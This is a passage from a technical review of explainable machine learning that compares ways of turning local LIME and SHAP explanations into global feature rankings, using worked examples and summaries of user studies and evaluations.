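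Other user studies are relevant to submodular pick but do not test it. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) used it to choose ten training questions for each of four explanation methods, again with fake hotel reviews and 100 crowd workers. Every group's questions came from submodular pick, so the experiment could compare the explanation methods but could not show whether the selection helped. *DeepSeer* (2023) compared a tool for understanding recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time, with ordinary LIME. Only two of the participants who used LIME worked out a global explanation of the model, and one complained that it was hard to summarise patterns in a large dataset with many classes. People apparently need help getting from single explanations to an understanding of the whole model, but the study did not show them explanations chosen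 by submodular pick.

Apart from a comparison of SP-LIME with clustered explanations among credit practitioners, there seems to be little evidence on whether submodular pick helps people judge a model, even though it comes with the standard LIME package. There seem to be few if any direct tests from 2024 to 2026. A researcher could test this fairly easily by limiting people to ten explanations and comparing submodular pick with a ranked list of features and with explanations of the model's mistakes.

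### How practitioners use the picks: predicting chronic homelessness

Practitioners have sometimes used the picks for more than these experiments tested. VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness*, trained a neural network on the shelter records of 6,521 people in London, Canada, to predict whether a client would be chronically homeless six months later. They defined chronic homelessness as at least 180 days of shelter stays in a year. In cross-validation, the network found 92.1 per cent of such cases, and 65.1 per cent of the people it flagged were true cases.

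They ran submodular pick on 20 per cent of the combined training and validation data and drew the result as a single bar chart, with one signed weight for each feature or range of values. They wrote that these weights "constitute the global model explanation". According to the chart, recent shelter stays, a high total number of stays, being over 52 and a lack of housing subsidies raised the predicted risk of chronic homelessness, while being 26 or younger lowered it.

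VanBerlo and colleagues described the weights as independent of any specific example. But LIME fits each weight around one client, so this reading assumes that the weight would be similar for other clients. Being over 52 might matter a lot for someone with a few recent stays and hardly at all for someone who has lived in a shelter all year. The researchers used 40,000 perturbed samples, eight times LIME's default, to make each explanation more stable. This reduces random noise, but it cannot make a weight from one client apply to another.

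The chart also relies on the picked clients being representative of the rest. VanBerlo and colleagues wrote that submodular pick maximally covers the model's input space, but its objective counts features, not clients, so it could leave out a large group of clients if other picked explanations already showed all of that group's features. If two picked explanations had different weights for the same feature range, drawing one bar required choosing one weight or combining them, and the main text does not explain how this was done.

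The global reading may be roughly right in this case. The main patterns agree with earlier research on homelessness, which VanBerlo and colleagues took as support for the explanation. This is reassuring, although a network can use a sensible feature in an odd way. A logistic regression trained on the same data scored 74.2 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that were correct, compared with 76.3 for the neural network. Because a model with one fixed weight per feature did almost as well, the network's behaviour may be close to linear, and weights from one client may carry over to others reasonably well. The researchers could have checked this by using the chart's weights to predict the network's output for clients outside the picked set.

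## How are many local weights turned into one importance score per feature?

Submodular pick computes a global importance score for every feature, but only to help choose explanations. An analyst can also read the scores as a ranked list, which takes a minute and draws on every explained input instead of a chosen few. The order depends on the pooling rule, the formula that turns each column of the explanation matrix into one number. On the five film reviews, "plot" ranks first under LIME's own rule, while "superb" ranks first under three later rules.

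### Adding up the weights: LIME's rule and mean absolute SHAP

LIME's submodular pick scores each feature by the square root of its summed absolute weights. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, describe the two assumptions behind this rule. The first is that a feature with larger local weights has a larger effect on the model. They find this reasonable within one explanation but doubtful across explanations, because the size of a weight also depends on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction that the surrogate approximates. The second is that more frequent features matter more, which in text favours words like "the" and "is". Suppose "the" appears in all 1,000 reviews in a dataset with a weight of 0.04, and "superb" appears in 50 of them with a weight of 0.60. The sums are 40 and 30, so "the"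 ranks higher.

The usual way to pool SHAP values is to average their absolute values over all n explained inputs:

I_j = (1/n) Σ_i |φ_ij|

Here φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j for input i. Mean absolute SHAP is LIME's score squared and divided by n, so it ranks features in the same order as LIME's rule when both are applied to the same table of numbers. It therefore also favors frequent words. This matters less for tabular data, where every row has a value in every column.

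According to *φ-Table* (2025), a ranking of this kind is still the common way to report SHAP results for a whole model, although it leaves out the direction of each effect and how certain or stable the score is. *InstaSHAP* (2025) instead proposes checking the variance of a feature's SHAP values over all inputs. If the variance is above zero, the feature has an effect at some inputs. A SHAP value of zero at one input is weak evidence that the feature has no effect, because an effect that rises and falls like a cosine wave must cross zero somewhere.

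### Averaging over occurrences

To remove the advantage of common words, van der Linden and colleagues divided the sum by the number of explanations that use the feature:

I_j = Σ_i |W_ij| / (number of inputs i with W_ij ≠ 0)

They proposed this rule as part of GALE (Global Aggregations of Local Explanations). It assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. This assumption fails for a word that decides one class but has little effect in documents of other classes, because those occurrences lower its average. The rule also doesn't account for how often a word is important. A misspelling that occurs in one review with a weight of 0.70 would outrank "superb" even if "superb" had a weight of 0.60 in a thousand reviews.

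The denominator counts only non-zero weights, so it excludes occurrences where the word was not among the K that LIME selected. If a word appears in 100 reviews and LIME selects it in one, with a weight of 0.30, its score is 0.30. Dividing by all 100 occurrences would give 0.003. The two scores are equal only when LIME selects the word in every review that contains it.

Averaging over occurrences is still in use. For a language model that detects dementia from speech transcripts, *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) averages each word's attributions over its occurrences twice, once keeping their signs and once using absolute values.

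### Weighting by homogeneity

GALE's other rule keeps LIME's score but shrinks it for features that matter in documents of many different classes. It has four steps:

1. Sort the explained inputs by predicted class and compute LIME's score for feature j separately within each class.
2. Divide each class's score by the total over classes. The results, p_cj, add up to 1 and show how the feature's importance is spread.
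3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the spread, H_j = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj. It is zero if all the importance falls in one class, and largest if the importance is spread evenly.
4. Multiply LIME's score by 1 − (H_j − H_min)/(H_max − H_min), where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature.

Suppose the black-box model classifies film reviews 1 and 5 as positive and the rest as negative. "Superb" and "dull" each appear in only one class, so their entropy is zero and they keep their full scores. "The" splits 45 to 55 per cent between the classes, the most even split in the table, so its multiplier is zero. "Plot" scores 0.548 among positive reviews and 0.949 among negative ones, a split of 37 to 63 per cent. Its multiplier is 0.045, which cuts its score from 1.095 to 0.05.

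The rule assumes that important features distinguish between classes. It measures this with the predicted class and absolute weights, so it can give a low score to a word with a consistent effect. Suppose Review 4 also contained "superb", again with a weight of +0.60, but the model still classified the review as negative because of everything else in it. The word's importance would split evenly between the two classes, its entropy would be the highest in the table and its score would fall to zero, even though it pushed both predictions in the same direction by the same amount.

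### NormLIME and the mistaken L2 norm

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that use a feature, but they multiply each absolute weight by its share of the explanation:

S_j = average, over inputs i with W_ij ≠ 0, of |W_ij| · |W_ij| / Σ_k |W_ik|

The assumption is that a weight should count for more if it makes up a larger share of its explanation's total absolute weight. In Review 1, the absolute weights add up to 0.94, so "superb" has a share of 0.60/0.94, or 64 per cent, and a score of 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.383. In Reviews 2 and 4, "plot" has an 88 per cent share because the only other word is "the".

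A word may have a large share of an explanation only because the explanation's total weight is small. "The" accounts for 100 per cent of Review 5's explanation, where the model apparently reacted to no other word, and this review supplies about three quarters of the word's NormLIME score. The score is still tiny because NormLIME multiplies the share by the small original weight. Averaging the shares alone would be much worse, giving "the" 0.27 and nearly erasing the difference between "superb" (0.64), "plot" (0.61) and "dull" (0.60).

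When Ahern and colleagues compare their rule with the one in submodular pick, they write the older score as an L2 norm, √(Σ_i W_ij²). The original formula does not square the weights. Squaring makes one large weight count for more than several small ones with the same total. In the film example, the L2 norm gives both "superb" and "plot" 0.60, whereas the original formula puts "plot" well ahead. Their experiments use the L2 version as the LIME baseline, so they do not test LIME's original rule.

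### Why the rankings disagree

Applied to the same five explanations, the rules give these scores. The second row treats the entries as if they were SHAP values.

| Rule | the | superb | plot | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's square root of the sum | 0.447 | 0.775 | 1.095 | 0.707 |
| Mean absolute value over all inputs | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average over occurrences | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
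| Homogeneity weighting | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.707 |
| NormLIME | 0.011 | 0.383 | 0.183 | 0.298 |

"Plot" ranks first under LIME's rule because four explanations use it. Averaging over occurrences divides its total weight of 1.20 by four, which drops it to third place. NormLIME does the same, with an adjustment for shares that is too small here to change the order. Under homogeneity weighting, "plot" ranks lower because it matters in both positive and negative reviews, not because its weight is divided by the number of occurrences.

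All of these rankings are valid. LIME's rule measures roughly how much of the model's behaviour on this dataset involves a word, while the average measures how much a word matters when it is present. The total is probably more useful for finding a spurious feature that affects thousands of predictions, and the average is better for finding words that could flip a single prediction. All five rows drop the signs, so none of them shows that "plot" can push predictions in either direction.

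### Tables: units, bins and values

Local weights for text are easy to combine because they all measure the change in the prediction when a word is present. In tabular data, a weight also depends on the column's units. If a surrogate gives income in pounds a weight of 0.00002, it will give income in thousands of pounds a weight of 0.02, and the feature will rank much higher although the model has not changed. Rescaling every column to the same spread before fitting the surrogate avoids this. Knab and colleagues list normalisation among the usual preparations for using LIME on tabular data.

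By default, the lime package splits numerical features into quartile ranges, which also makes the units comparable because each weight describes the effect of being inside a range. But this divides a feature's total absolute weight among up to four columns. Suppose a feature has an average absolute weight of 0.2 over 100 inputs, for a total of 20. In one column it would score √20 = 4.47 under LIME's rule. Split evenly over four ranges, each range totals 5 and scores 2.24. A categorical feature that has the same value for almost every input stays in one column. With a total of 8, it scores 2.83 and outranks all four ranges, even though its total is less than half that of the numerical feature. An analyst who wants one score per original feature should add the absolute weights of its ranges before taking the root. Adding the four roots instead gives 8.94, twice the correct score of 4.47.

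Local weights can also be multiplied by feature values before they are pooled, which can change the ranking. Consider a linear model of loan default in which each missed payment adds 0.10 to the predicted risk and each year of account age subtracts 0.02. By weight alone, missed payments are five times as important as account age. But suppose 95 per cent of applicants have missed no payments and the rest have missed two, while the typical applicant's account is five years older or younger than average. Multiplying each weight by the distance between the applicant's value and the mean gives an average contribution of 0.019 for missed payments and 0.10 for account age, so account age is now about five times as important.

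For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. LIME with unbinned numerical features returns only the coefficient, so the two methods are likely to rank features differently on tabular data, even when the same rule pools their local scores. The coefficient is more useful for predicting what would happen if an applicant missed another payment, while the SHAP value is more useful for explaining why applicants' predictions differ.

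RuleFit, a method that fits one linear model to the original features and to yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, scores a feature's linear term in the same way, as the absolute coefficient times the distance from the mean. For each rule that contains the feature, it then adds the rule's absolute effect divided by the number of features in the rule. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) shows how this can mislead. If a rule dampens a feature's linear effect, the feature has less influence on the prediction, but its RuleFit importance goes up because the absolute values add. Pooled local weights have the same problem if a table contains several versions of one quantity, such as income and the logarithm of income. The analyst should add their signed contributions for each input before taking absolute values.

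### A score of zero does not make a feature safe to drop

Many scientists use mean absolute SHAP to discard features. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that even a score of exactly zero does not guarantee that a feature has little influence on the model. Their counterexample uses data spread around a ring, but the same effect appears with four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let the model return x₁ when x₂ is 0, and −3x₁ otherwise. Then x₁ gets a score of zero, even though the model's output equals x₁ on all four points.

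At the point (1, 0), where the output is 1, the SHAP value of x₁ works out as follows:

- The model's average output over the data is 0. If x₁ = 1 becomes known first, x₂ still varies as it does in its own column. Half the time it is 0 and the output is 1. The other half, the output is −3. The expected output is −1, a change of −1.
- If x₂ = 0 becomes known first, the expected output stays at 0. Learning x₁ then raises it to 1, a change of +1.
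- The SHAP value is the average of the two changes, which is 0.

The other three points also give 0, so x₁ has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero and x₂ gets all the credit for the model's output. This happens because the calculation evaluates the model on combinations such as (1, 1) that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour there cancels out its behaviour on the real points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fix is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled data includes points like (1, 1), where the SHAP value of x₁ is −2, so the score of x₁ rises to about 0.5. They proved that a feature has a SHAP value of zero throughout this extended set of points if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on it there. They also proved that a small score on shuffled data limits how much removing the feature can change the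 model, and that this holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, regardless of its accuracy. Their counterexample is contrived, and they built it with an optimisation program. But training doesn't control what a model does with combinations of feature values it has never seen, and correlated features leave many such combinations.

A feature can also affect a model's predictions without improving them. Sarpong and Commey contrast pooled SHAP values with SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss over the whole dataset and so divides its predictive performance among the features. A feature that the model has overfitted can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and contribute nothing to accuracy. Citing published counterexamples, Sarpong and Commey also warn against using any global Shapley score to select features without checking that the score matches the goal of the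 selection.

### Testing the rules by removing words

Van der Linden and colleagues tested LIME's rule, the average and homogeneity weighting by deleting words in the order of each global ranking and measuring how fast the black-box model's prediction changed. For every test document, they removed the highest-ranked word it contained, then the next, up to K words. Their metric is

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · average over documents of Σ_{k=0..K} [ f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words) ]

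where f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The name stands for area over the perturbation curve. A higher value means that the ranking put influential words first.

We can calculate the AOPC for Review 1, using the LIME surrogate in place of the model. The predicted probability for the full review is 0.99. LIME's rule removes "plot" first, which lowers the probability by 0.30, and then "superb", which brings the total drop to 0.90. With K = 2, the AOPC is (0 + 0.30 + 0.90)/3 = 0.40. The average over occurrences removes "superb" first, so the total drops are 0.60 and 0.90 and the AOPC is 0.50.

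They ran the test on two neural networks:

| | Sentiment | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp | about 20,000 posts |
| Classes | 2 | 20 |
| Type of network | recurrent (LSTM) | convolutional |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | about 0.75 |
| Words removed per document | up to 20 | up to 50 |

On both tasks, LIME's rule did only slightly better than removing words at random, and its first few removals changed the predictions no more than random ones did. The average and homogeneity weighting both did clearly better, with the average slightly ahead on sentiment and homogeneity weighting ahead by a wider margin on the newsgroups.

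Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. With two classes, one explanation describes a word's effect on both, but with twenty it covers only the predicted class. A word that is decisive for one class then gets low weights in documents from the others, which lower its average. Their lists of the top ten words for eight of the newsgroups fit this account. LIME's rule gave a mix of informative words, common words and punctuation, averaging gave meaningful words that often did not separate the classes, and homogeneity weighting gave distinct groups of words for most classes.

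The poor result for LIME's rule matters because submodular pick uses the same score to decide which features a reader should see, but the result comes from two small models. The metric is also a poor match for all three rules. It counts a removal as a success only if the probability of the predicted class goes down, while the rules pool absolute weights and ignore which class a word supports. In Review 3, which the model classifies as negative, removing "plot" would make the model more confident and so count against any ranking that put "plot" first.

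### A second test reverses part of the result

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, repeated the comparison with a newer language model, DeBERTa, and a different local method, Anchor. A word counts as an anchor in a document if the model's prediction almost always stays the same when the other words are randomly changed. Each occurrence is either an anchor or not, so there are no weights to add up. LIME's rule becomes the square root of the number of times a word is an anchor, and the average becomes the share of its occurrences that are anchors.

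They expected both to go wrong, in opposite directions, and proposed a third score. It treats anchors as noisy labels, correct with probability α, and estimates how likely each word is to be a genuine anchor. With α = 0.5, the setting they used, a word's score before a smoothing step that keeps the order is

2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (its share of all non-anchor occurrences)

Invented counts for a dataset with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 other occurrences show the differences:

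| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Square root | Average | Score of Mor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 5,000 | 7.07 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| broke | 30 | 50 | 5.48 | 0.38 | 0.060 |
| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root ranks "the" first, the average ranks "narrower" first, and only the third score ranks "broke" first, a word that is often an anchor and seldom anything else. The word lists from the experiments show a similar pattern. For toy reviews that the model classified as genuine, the average's list included words like "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", while the square root's list included "it", "the" and "to" along with "disappointment" and "broke".

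They tested all the rules by removing the top 20 words on four datasets, two of tweets and two of Amazon reviews. This time the average did worst. The square root and homogeneity weighting did about as well as the new score.

The two studies removed words differently, so their results don't really contradict each other. Van der Linden and colleagues removed K words from every document, so if a document lacked a rare word at the top of the ranking, the next word on the list took its place. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top words of the whole ranking, and left a document unchanged if it contained none of them. Removing rare words this way changes few documents, which probably explains most of the average's fall. The square root may have gained from the switch to Anchor, since "the" scores only when it passes Anchor's test, whereas LIME can give it a small weight in every document.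 Homogeneity weighting had little effect, because most words were anchors for only one class and so had very low entropy.

The test by Mor and colleagues is more relevant to someone who intends to read a list of 20 words, although they acknowledge that it cannot detect every difference in usefulness. The square root scored well despite the stop words in its list. Based on the lists, they argued that their own score was more useful, and they checked some of its words directly by appending short sentences to documents of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when "usual" replaced "small". Across eight such sentences, accuracy dropped by 32 to 62 per cent with the highly ranked word and by 0 to 8 per cent with a substitute. Because they wrote the sentences by hand, the results illustrate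 what a pooled ranking can reveal but do not show how often it does so.

### NormLIME's user study and retraining test

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Every image has the same pixel positions, so pooling by column makes sense. They trained a convolutional network with 99.04 per cent accuracy and made one picture per digit showing the pixels that each method identified as important for that digit. For each digit's picture, they applied the NormLIME formula only to images that the network assigned to that digit.

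They recruited people with graduate degrees on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose, from four pictures at a time, the one that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing the digit from the other nine. After they removed responses that failed attention checks, 83 surveys remained:

| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 57% |
| LIME (L2 norm) | 438 | 26% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9% |
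| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8% |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad use the network's gradients on noisy copies of an image, and Ahern and colleagues averaged each over ten images per digit. They acknowledge that neither method was meant for explaining a whole class. NormLIME's lead is far too large to be chance. But the participants could not know which pixels the network used, so their votes show which picture looked like the most sensible explanation of a digit. If a network relied on strange pixels, a faithful picture of them would lose this vote.

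In the retraining test, Ahern and colleagues ranked the features by each method, deleted the lowest-ranked ones, retrained the network on the rest and measured how much the error increased. A good ranking should let many features be deleted with little increase in error.

With pixels as the features, NormLIME matched or beat the best alternatives until half the pixels were deleted, at which point neither its error nor SHAP's had increased. Once 60 per cent or more were deleted, both SHAP and the LIME baseline beat NormLIME. NormLIME did better on the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer. Deleting 30 per cent of those raised accuracy from 99.06 to 99.31 per cent, and with 80 per cent deleted the error had not increased, whereas LIME's had risen by 0.3 points. These are small differences on an easy dataset. The improvement to 99.31 per cent amounts to about 25 of the 10,000 test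 images.

Retraining also lets the new network learn to use whatever remains after the deletion, so the test measures which features the task requires. A pixel that the original network relied on heavily will look unimportant if its neighbour carries the same information. The result therefore supports NormLIME more as a way to select features than as a description of a particular black-box model. Removing words without retraining tests such a description more directly.

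### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have compared LIME's rule, the average, homogeneity weighting and NormLIME on the same recent model. Newer work tests parts of the problem, and some of it suggests that the formula is not the most important choice.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, pooled explanations of a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. They sorted words into two collections according to whether their attributions favoured "AI" or "human". They then applied two formulas, the score of Mor and colleagues and a log odds ratio that finds words used disproportionately in one collection compared with the other. With each formula, they compared pooling over the whole dataset with pooling separately for each dialogue act, meaning the purpose of a phrase, such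 as stating the number of travellers. Separate pooling identified more influential words with both formulas, on both datasets and for both classes (p < 0.05 each time). They did not test the formulas against each other, but their results show that the choice of inputs to pool over can matter with either one.

Each explanation can also be rescaled before averaging, as NormLIME does with its shares. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) sets up a comparison of four ways to rescale: dividing by the L2 norm, by the sum of absolute values or by the largest value, and replacing the values with ranks. It pools over repeated fits of a model, not over inputs, but the same reasoning applies. All four leave the top features of each individual explanation unchanged, so any difference in the final list comes from the pooling.

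A test that compares a pooled ranking with local explanations can be biased against the pooled ranking. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether the size of a SHAP value, local or pooled, predicts how much a language model's output changes when the researchers switch off one of its internal features for a given sentence. The pooled scores correlate less well with these changes than the local ones, partly because many globally important features are inactive in any one sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Similarly, removing the word "superb" has no effect on a review that does not contain it.

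In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) computed two global scores per feature and kept only the features that passed on both. One score is the average of the absolute values. The other is the absolute value of the signed average, which is low for features like "plot" whose effects cancel. They did not test the two scores against each other. In one experiment, they used synthetic data with 20 informative channels and 20 useless ones, and produced local explanations with two attribution methods, each with two choices of what replaces a missing value. With the same pooling every time, the four versions selected 19, 9, 4 and 2 informative channels, and none selected a useless one. The best version replaced missing values with an average of typical examples from each class, and the worst used zeros.

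## When does a single global score misdescribe the model?

The pooling rules in the previous section produce different rankings, but they all reduce each column of the explanation matrix to a single number. For some columns, no single number is adequate. The simplest example is a feature that raises the prediction for some inputs and lowers it for others.

### A feature that works in both directions

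Suppose a black-box model uses outdoor temperature (x₁) and home type (x₂) to predict how far a home's electricity use will be above or below average. In the 80 per cent of homes with air conditioning, use rises with temperature and the model returns x₁. The other 20 per cent have electric heating, so use falls as temperature rises and the model returns −x₁. Temperature follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of home type.

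A faithful local surrogate gives temperature a weight of +1 in a home with air conditioning and −1 in a home with electric heating. If 80% of homes have air conditioning and 20% have electric heating, the signed average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is not the weight in any home. The mean absolute weight is 1, which is the correct size for every home but doesn't show whether temperature raises or lowers the prediction.

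Fitting one straight line to the model's outputs also gives a slope of 0.6. This matches the signed average, as expected when the features are normally distributed. The line explains 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance. Adding home type to the regression does not improve the fit, because the average output is zero for both types of home.

Homes with electric heating are a fifth of the total but account for 80 per cent of the line's squared error. On a day when x₁ is 2, the line predicts 1.2 for every home. The model's output is 2 for a home with air conditioning, so the line is off by 0.8. For a home with electric heating, the output is −2, so the line is off by 3.2 and has the wrong sign. Over all temperatures, the line's mean squared error is 0.16 for homes with air conditioning and 2.56 for homes with electric heating. Predicting zero every day for the homes with electric heating would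 reduce their mean squared error to 1.

If the two types of home are equally common, the positive and negative effects cancel and the signed average is 0. The fitted line is flat and explains none of the variance, although temperature and home type together determine the output exactly. An analyst who looked only at the signed average would discard a feature the model depends on.

Weights can also cancel when every input follows the same rule. If a model returns x₁², its slope is 2x₁, which is negative below zero and positive above it. These slopes average to zero over any distribution symmetric around zero, but a single curve would still describe the feature's effect for every input. In the electricity example, a single curve is not enough because the analyst also has to know the home type.

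The easiest precaution is to report the spread of the weights next to their average. In the 80/20 example, the standard deviation is 0.8, larger than the average of 0.6. A feature with a weight of 0.6 at every input would have the same average but a standard deviation of zero.

### How SHAP values divide up a reversal

SHAP explains the same model differently. For a heated home on the day when x₁ is 2, the output is −2, while the average output over all homes and days is 0. If temperature is known first, the expected output rises to 1.2, because a home at that temperature probably has air conditioning. If home type is known first, the expected output stays at 0, and learning the temperature then lowers it to −2. Temperature's SHAP value is the average of +1.2 and −2, which is −0.4, and home type gets the remaining −1.6. For a home with air conditioning on the same day, temperature gets 1.6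 and home type 0.4.

Temperature looks like a minor factor in heated homes, even though its local slope is as steep there as anywhere else. Pooled over the whole dataset, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.54 for temperature and 0.26 for home type. If the two home types were equally common, both features would score 0.40. Averaging signed SHAP values would be pointless, because if the features are independent and the analyst explains the same data that supplies the baseline, the average is zero for every feature, whatever the model does.

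SHAP can also credit a feature at inputs where the model ignores it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses only X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is negative, and only X₃ and X₄ when X₆ is positive. When X₆ is negative, changing X₃ doesn't affect the output, but X₃ still gets a SHAP value proportional to its coefficient in the other region and to the probability that X₆ is positive. If that probability is one half, the SHAP value is a quarter of the coefficient times the distance of X₃ from its mean, compared with three quarters at inputs where the model uses X₃.

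Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure of the method, and they find that LIME also struggles to identify the features that matter locally in such a model. One could reply that a SHAP value explains the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, and that the average includes inputs where X₃ matters. That seems a fair defence of a single SHAP value, but it is less helpful for interpreting a pooled score, since part of that score may come from inputs where the feature has no effect.

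### A strong effect on a few inputs

A mean absolute weight can also hide how a feature's influence is distributed. Suppose one feature has a local weight of 10 for 1 per cent of inputs and 0 for the rest, while another has a weight of 0.1 for every input. Both have a mean absolute weight of 0.1, and they also tie under LIME's square-root rule. If the inputs were patients and the first feature were a drug that is dangerous in combination with a rare condition, a hospital would not want to treat the two features as equally important.

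Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, proposed that developers look at four statistics for each feature instead of one:

- The mean absolute value, which is the usual score.
- The range, which is the highest value minus the lowest, with signs kept. A single extreme input can make it large.
- The typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th. It ignores extreme inputs and picks up effects on larger groups.
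- The frequency in the top three, which is the share of inputs for which the feature has one of the three largest absolute values.

They applied these to SHAP values, but an analyst can calculate them for local weights in the same way. The table shows the first three statistics and the signed average for the invented features in this section. The fourth would depend on the model's other features.

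| Local weights | Signed average | Mean absolute | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 for 50%, −1 for 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 for all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 for 1%, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 for all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

No single column distinguishes all five features. The rare effect shows up in the range but not in the typical range, and only the signed average differs between the 80/20 and 50/50 cases.

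The range is much less informative for SHAP values, because these vary with the feature's value even when its effect is constant. With equal numbers of the two types of home, temperature's SHAP value is x₁/2 in one type and −x₁/2 in the other. Since x₁ is symmetric around zero, these values have the same distribution as the SHAP values of a feature with a fixed slope of 0.5. The mean absolute value, the range and the typical range are therefore the same whether or not the feature's effect reverses direction. The analyst can see the difference only by plotting the SHAP values against the feature, which gives an X if the effect reverses and a single line if it doesn't.

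### The four statistics on real data

Okeson and colleagues calculated the statistics for two models. One used the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other used data from NHANES, a health survey, to predict a person's risk of death. Age had the highest mean absolute SHAP value in both.

On the Adult data, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but it was among the three most influential features for only 20 per cent of people. Hours worked per week scored 0.43 but was in the top three for 34 per cent. A developer who read only the usual ranking would probably assume that capital gain matters to most predictions. If capital gain had no effect on the 80 per cent of people for whom it was not in the top three, its mean absolute SHAP among the other 20 per cent would be 3.65, five times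 its overall score.

Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP and second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Those losses could be an error in the data or a real pattern, and a developer would have to look at those people to tell which. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked highly by typical range. The red cell count may therefore matter for a few outliers, while the white cell count matters for a larger group.

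### What developers did with four rankings

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning developers about how they used interpretability tools. All ten said they used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, although the researchers had not set out to study global rankings. The developers used it to get an overall sense of a model, check it against their expectations, decide which features to study further and explain the model to others. Several already knew about its weaknesses, including that it can understate rare features with a large influence.

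Seven of the ten took part in a second study. Each worked through two notebooks about one of the models in about an hour. The first notebook contained the usual ranking and plots of each feature's SHAP values. The second added rankings by the other three statistics. With each notebook, the participants had to say what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and how they would start to debug it.

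Three participants looked for features that ranked highly in every list and became more confident about those. Five looked for disagreements between the lists and used them to decide what to investigate. One of these five had named capital gain as influential after the first notebook, but concluded after comparing the lists that outliers in the data had pulled up its mean. Another examined diastolic blood pressure because of how often it ranked in the top three, and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which are almost certainly errors or missing values.

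The participants also became less sure that they understood the model. One said that the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" about the importance of each feature, and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, since they thought the usual ranking made people overconfident. The participants could have seen the same disagreements in the first notebook, which contained plots of all the SHAP values, but they generally did not. This suggests that how a tool presents the values matters as well as what it makes available.

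The study is small and cannot show that anyone understood the models better. Okeson and colleagues didn't test whether the participants' revised descriptions were more accurate, and people may become less confident because they have more charts to reconcile. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so taking a second look at the same model may also have lowered their confidence. The participants were all experienced users of such tools, and they mostly followed written suggestions about how to use each statistic. The errors in the blood pressure data are a more convincing result, because they are worth finding however the participants felt.

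### Group averages and individual cases

Okeson and colleagues warn that a single summary can lead to ecological fallacies, which means drawing a conclusion about an individual from a statistic about a group. They cite a 1950 paper by W. S. Robinson on correlations between groups and the behaviour of individuals.

Capital gain ranks third in importance in the pooled explanations, but for four people in five it was not in the top three. Its pooled rank therefore doesn't show that it mattered to a particular person's prediction. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them needs the explanation of their own prediction. Similarly, if a model treats older patients differently from everyone else, an average over all patients may show little sign of it.

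The signed average in the electricity example is still correct for the homes as a group. If the temperature rose by one unit everywhere, the model's predictions would rise by exactly 0.6 per home on average, which is what a grid operator needs in order to plan for total demand. The fallacy arises only when the operator applies that average to a single home, for example by telling the owner of a heated home to expect higher bills in a heatwave.

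### Plotting one curve for each input

Analysts can avoid choosing a statistic by plotting the effects themselves. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced individual conditional expectation plots, or ICE plots, which take four steps:

1. Choose one input and hold all its features fixed except the one of interest.
2. Replace that feature with a series of other values and record the black-box model's output for each.
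3. Draw the outputs as a curve.
4. Repeat for the other inputs, with all the curves on the same axes.

Averaging the curves gives the partial dependence plot, an older and more common summary. In the electricity example, an ICE plot for temperature consists of rising lines with a slope of 1 and falling lines with a slope of −1. The partial dependence plot is a single line with a slope of 0.6.
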